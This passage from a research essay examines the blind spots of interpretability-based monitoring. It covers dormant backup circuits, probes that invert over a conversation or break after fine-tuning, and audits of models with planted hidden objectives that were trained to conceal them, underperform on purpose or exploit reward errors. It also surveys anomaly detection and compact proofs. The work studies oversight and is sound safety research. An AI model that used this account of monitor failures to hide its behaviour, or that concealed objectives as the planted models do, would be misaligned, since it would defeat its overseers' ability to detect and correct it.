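Here own_r is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons. In 52 of the 68 cases the slope γ_r was negative, which makes the component a counterweight. Suppose own_r = −0.5 and γ_r = −1.5. With the normal signal, the component contributes −2 to the right answer, and without the signal it contributes −0.5. Removing the signal therefore raises the component's contribution by 1.5, which looks like repair even though nothing has switched on.

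If this account is right, engineers could measure a counterweight by slightly weakening the main component instead of deleting it. The weights connecting the two components also partly predicted the size of the slope. However, the evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and the relationship is linear only within the signal's normal range.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the rest of the model is intact. The two can have the same activation, the same local influence on the output, and no effect when deleted alone. Similarly, in Ahmad and colleagues' formula, a component with own_r = 1.5 and γ_r = −1.5 normally contributes nothing but contributes 1.5 once the signal is gone.

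In a well-documented example from GPT-2's name-completion task, three attention heads normally copy the right name to the output, and eight others can back them up. Deleting the three main heads changes the model's margin for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Deleting all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by deleting each candidate head with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranking the candidates by how much the effect of deletion grows. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The method takes only about two extra runs per candidate on each batch of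 prompts. But it requires already knowing the main pathway, and finding a further backup that acts only when both the main pathway and the first backups are gone would require another round of deletions.

A monitor doesn't need to cover a backup pathway that is inactive in the intact model. But using the same monitor to check whether an engineer has successfully suppressed the variable is dangerous, because the reading would fall to zero while the backup kept the behaviour going.

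### Variables whose encoding changes

A direction that represents one thing at the start of a conversation may represent something else by the end. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. After a short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day", the probe ranked the wrong answers above the right ones.

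The researchers therefore trained a more robust probe on data that included opposite-day examples. They tested it on two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model claims spiritual powers. The probe's scores hardly changed on general science questions, but they inverted on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. Replaying a script that the model hadn't written was enough to cause the inversion. A story clearly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

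The model's representation of the facts may have changed, or the direction may always have tracked what the model's current character would assert. Either way, a team that rechecked its monitor on general knowledge would have found nothing wrong. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along such a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

Further training can make a probe useless. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 additional training steps, although the information was still in the activations. Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new models and fitted a linear map with a constant shift from one set of activations to the other. This needed no labels and restored the probes in all nine cases, whereas a rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance.

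*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about safety monitors. Compressing a model's weights mostly left the monitors working, but light fine-tuning often made them unreliable, and realigning the activations sometimes repaired them. The change may come early in fine-tuning, since *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction associated with refusal drifted most sharply in the first pass through the data. This blind spot is easier to manage than the others because rechecking a monitor after every update takes fairly little effort, but the recheck has to include the kinds of conversation that matter.

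An edit can also remain in the weights but stop working. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that a behaviour engineers had built into the weights by steering sometimes reverted after fine-tuning, even though the change to the weights persisted. The experiments didn't test whether the steering direction still controlled the behaviour. Engineers would have to test the behaviour again after fine-tuning, even if the edit is intact.

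### Harm spread over many harmless variables

Suppose ten variables each multiply the odds of a harmful action by 1.5, and the action has a probability of 1% when none is active. Any one variable raises the probability to about 1.5%, so a team that tested the variables one at a time would probably dismiss them all. But all ten together raise the probability to about 37%.

A linear probe could add up the ten effects if the team had labelled examples of the harmful action. It would do worse if the variables caused harm only in combination.

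*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives some idea of how common such combinations are. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that describes several layers of a model with a single code. In a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature at each neuron supplied, on average, only 30% of the neuron's total input from features. Keeping only that feature at each neuron preserved about 10% of what the full reconstruction achieved in the layer, so most of the computation in an ordinary dictionary involves several features at once. When the researchers penalised interactions during training, the share preserved rose to about 60%.

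The paper also reports early signs of significant interactions in sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in their input. This is suggestive, but researchers planted the behaviour deliberately.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Nobody knows how many natural dispositions auditors miss, but researchers can plant one and count how often auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model trained to exploit errors in its reward and to conceal that it did so. In a later auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that underperformed on purpose. Such games are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterward.

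In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests, and faking solutions to programming problems. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two more to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could send messages and set system prompts. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

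| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many varied prompts that force the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts in which the model continues plain text | 58.0% |

The most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals. Their advantage came from a second AI system that generated varied prompts. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

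Tools that used the model's internals helped on some models and hurt on others. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and the other half from example conversations. Among the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The hardest group was the models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on this group was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

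Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made little difference overall, but they helped with one model, which criticised proposals to regulate AI. The agent discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. For another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped. The agent usually found that behaviour once it had the model write users' messages, because many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

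The agent sometimes failed even when it had relevant evidence. On a model that faked programming solutions, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that forming the right hypothesis is harder than checking it.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's representations, while a natural disposition might be more spread out. The auditor also knows there is something to find. On the other hand, the researchers trained these models not to confess, and a model with a natural quirk might admit to it. The base model's own quirks also remained, and an agent that reported one of them got no credit. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing tools, but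 not for estimating what share of natural dispositions an audit would miss.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE splits each activation into a reconstruction and a remainder, and published scores can make the remainder look negligible. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. But a few extremely large values put nearly all of that variance along one direction, which is easy to reconstruct. Only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside that direction. The SAEs missed 33% of this small share, or about 0.04% of the total variance, so the overall score still looked almost perfect. On the other models they compared, the SAEs missed at least 12% of the variance outside the main direction.

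The remainder affects what the model does. Researchers can measure this effect by replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, which deletes the remainder, and seeing how much the model's predictions worsen. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, this worsening fell by up to 44%. The error outside that direction fell by about a third on Qwen but by less than 5% on the other models they tested.

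A different SAE could have captured some of the features in the remainder. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with SAEs trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialised SAEs left a smaller remainder than the general-purpose ones, and what remained was harder to describe with linear features. This supports the earlier suggestion to train SAEs on safety-relevant transcripts.

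Researchers often call the remainder "dark matter", but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that papers use the term for several different measurements, so their figures for the unexplained share aren't comparable. Like the scores for unstable features, these measurements are averages over ordinary text, so they could miss a variable that matters only in rare harmful episodes.

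### Putting a number on the gap

A team that can't see the other routes may still be able to limit how much harm they carry. Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful episodes that use the named variable, and that at most 30% of harmful episodes use another route. Let u be the share that use another route, and d the share of those that the probe happens to catch anyway. Then

overall detection = 0.95(1 − u) + du.

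We know nothing about d, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Detection is lowest when u = 0.3 and d = 0, which gives 0.95 × 0.7 = 66.5%. It is highest when u = 0.3 and d = 1, which gives 66.5% + 30% = 96.5%. The identified set therefore runs from 66.5% to 96.5%. More episodes that use the named variable would hardly narrow it, just as more data of the same kind would hardly help in the survey with missing answers.

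In the worst case, 33.5 of every 100 harmful episodes go undetected, and 30 of those use a route other than the named variable. A better probe for that variable could therefore catch only about a tenth of the missed episodes.

To guarantee 90% detection, the team would need 0.95(1 − u) to be at least 0.9, so u could be no more than about 5.3%. In principle, if 56 randomly chosen harmful episodes all used the named variable, the team could be 95% confident that u was below 5.3%. But it would have to draw the sample from all harmful episodes, including those that nobody has noticed, and use interventions to check that each sampled episode depended on the variable. Cooney and colleagues faced the same problem when they built test cases for lie detectors.

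The limit of 30% is an assumption in this example. Without some limit on u, overall detection could be anything from 0 to 100%.

### Proofs that assume the worst

Compact proofs use an explanation of a model to guarantee a minimum for its average performance. They apply the same worst-case reasoning to the model itself, by giving every unexplained part the values that would lower that performance the most.

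Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 one-layer transformers they trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models work by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. It is possible to prove a model's accuracy without knowing how it works, by running it on all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million), but a proof that uses the mechanism can check far fewer cases.

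| Proof | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's three main pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The models' true accuracy is 99.9% in every row. Using the full explanation cuts the computation by a factor of about 67 million, but the guaranteed accuracy drops to 70.2%, because the explanation is not exact and the proof has to use worst-case bounds on how the models differ from it.

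The main obstacle is that small possible errors add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and each unexplained part could shift the lead by at most 1. With three such parts, the lead is at least 2, so the answer is guaranteed. With six, the lead could fall to −1, so the proof can't guarantee the answer, even if the shifts nearly always cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues found that treating several matrices separately in this way gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

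The error bound can grow quickly with depth. In the method from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, each layer multiplies the bound from the layer before and adds its own error. If every layer doubles the bound and adds 1, a bound starting from zero reaches 1,023 after ten layers. The method could in principle turn a crosscoder into a proof automatically, but it gave useful bounds only for individual MLP layers and not for a whole model, even one with 33 million parameters.

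A proof also needs a formal definition of the behaviour, which is easy to give for "the largest number" but very hard for a safety-relevant behaviour such as deception. A guarantee of 95% average performance would still allow failures on 5% of inputs, which could be the dangerous ones. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. That might scale better, but it would give up the guarantee that makes proofs attractive.

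### Flagging an unfamiliar cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection requires much less understanding. Researchers record a model's activations on trusted episodes and flag any later episode where the activations look unusual, without having to know what caused the difference.

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary along each direction. Suppose trusted activations have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 10 along another, with no correlation between them. A shift of 4 is very unusual along the first direction but ordinary along the second.

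Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models with two modes. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and used a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned from easy questions answered in the normal mode, then had to pick out the faulty mode on harder questions with new names.

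One of the better detectors, which could also use unlabelled test data, had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, it could detect the unusual mode even when both modes would have given the same answer, and it did slightly better in those cases (0.806) than when the answers would have differed (0.766). Results were much better for arithmetic than for other subjects, where many of the Llama scores were close to chance. No detector worked on every model and task. Different detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, so combining them might not help much.

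The method needs only a trusted dataset and a short calculation for each new episode. Its main weakness is the trusted dataset, because if a harmful mechanism was already active in those episodes, the detector will treat it as normal. Harmless episodes can also look abnormal, for example when the questions become harder or the topic changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that researchers don't have to describe each mechanism, but they still need a good way to divide a network into mechanisms, and current dictionaries find active features instead.

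Anomaly detection could narrow the interval in the detection example. If a detector caught at least 40% of the episodes that use another route, the guaranteed minimum would rise from 66.5% to 78.5%. But an AUROC measured on planted quirks can't establish that catch rate for natural ones. For now, the detector provides another chance to notice harm, but we can't use it to bound how much goes unnoticed.

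### Would full recovery avoid the same blind spots?

A complete account of a model would name every variable, but someone would still have to recognise which ones were dangerous. The AuditBench agent saw relevant features but failed to understand what they meant. A complete account would contain millions of features, most of them irrelevant to safety.

A complete explanation would cover backups only if "complete" includes what the model does when parts of it are missing. A circuit can faithfully explain the intact model while omitting every dormant backup, as the original three heads in GPT-2 do. The weights determine how the model responds to any deletion, so the information is available in principle, but researchers would have to study the model with parts deleted as well as intact.

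An account that held for every input would cover changes of encoding within a conversation, but not the different model that further training produces. A narrow monitor then has the advantage, because a team can recheck one variable much faster than it can redo a complete analysis.

Even if the team knew every variable, harm that arises from combinations of variables would still be hard to detect. The team would have to work out what the variables do together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Gross and colleagues understood their toy models well, yet they could guarantee the models' full accuracy only by running every input.
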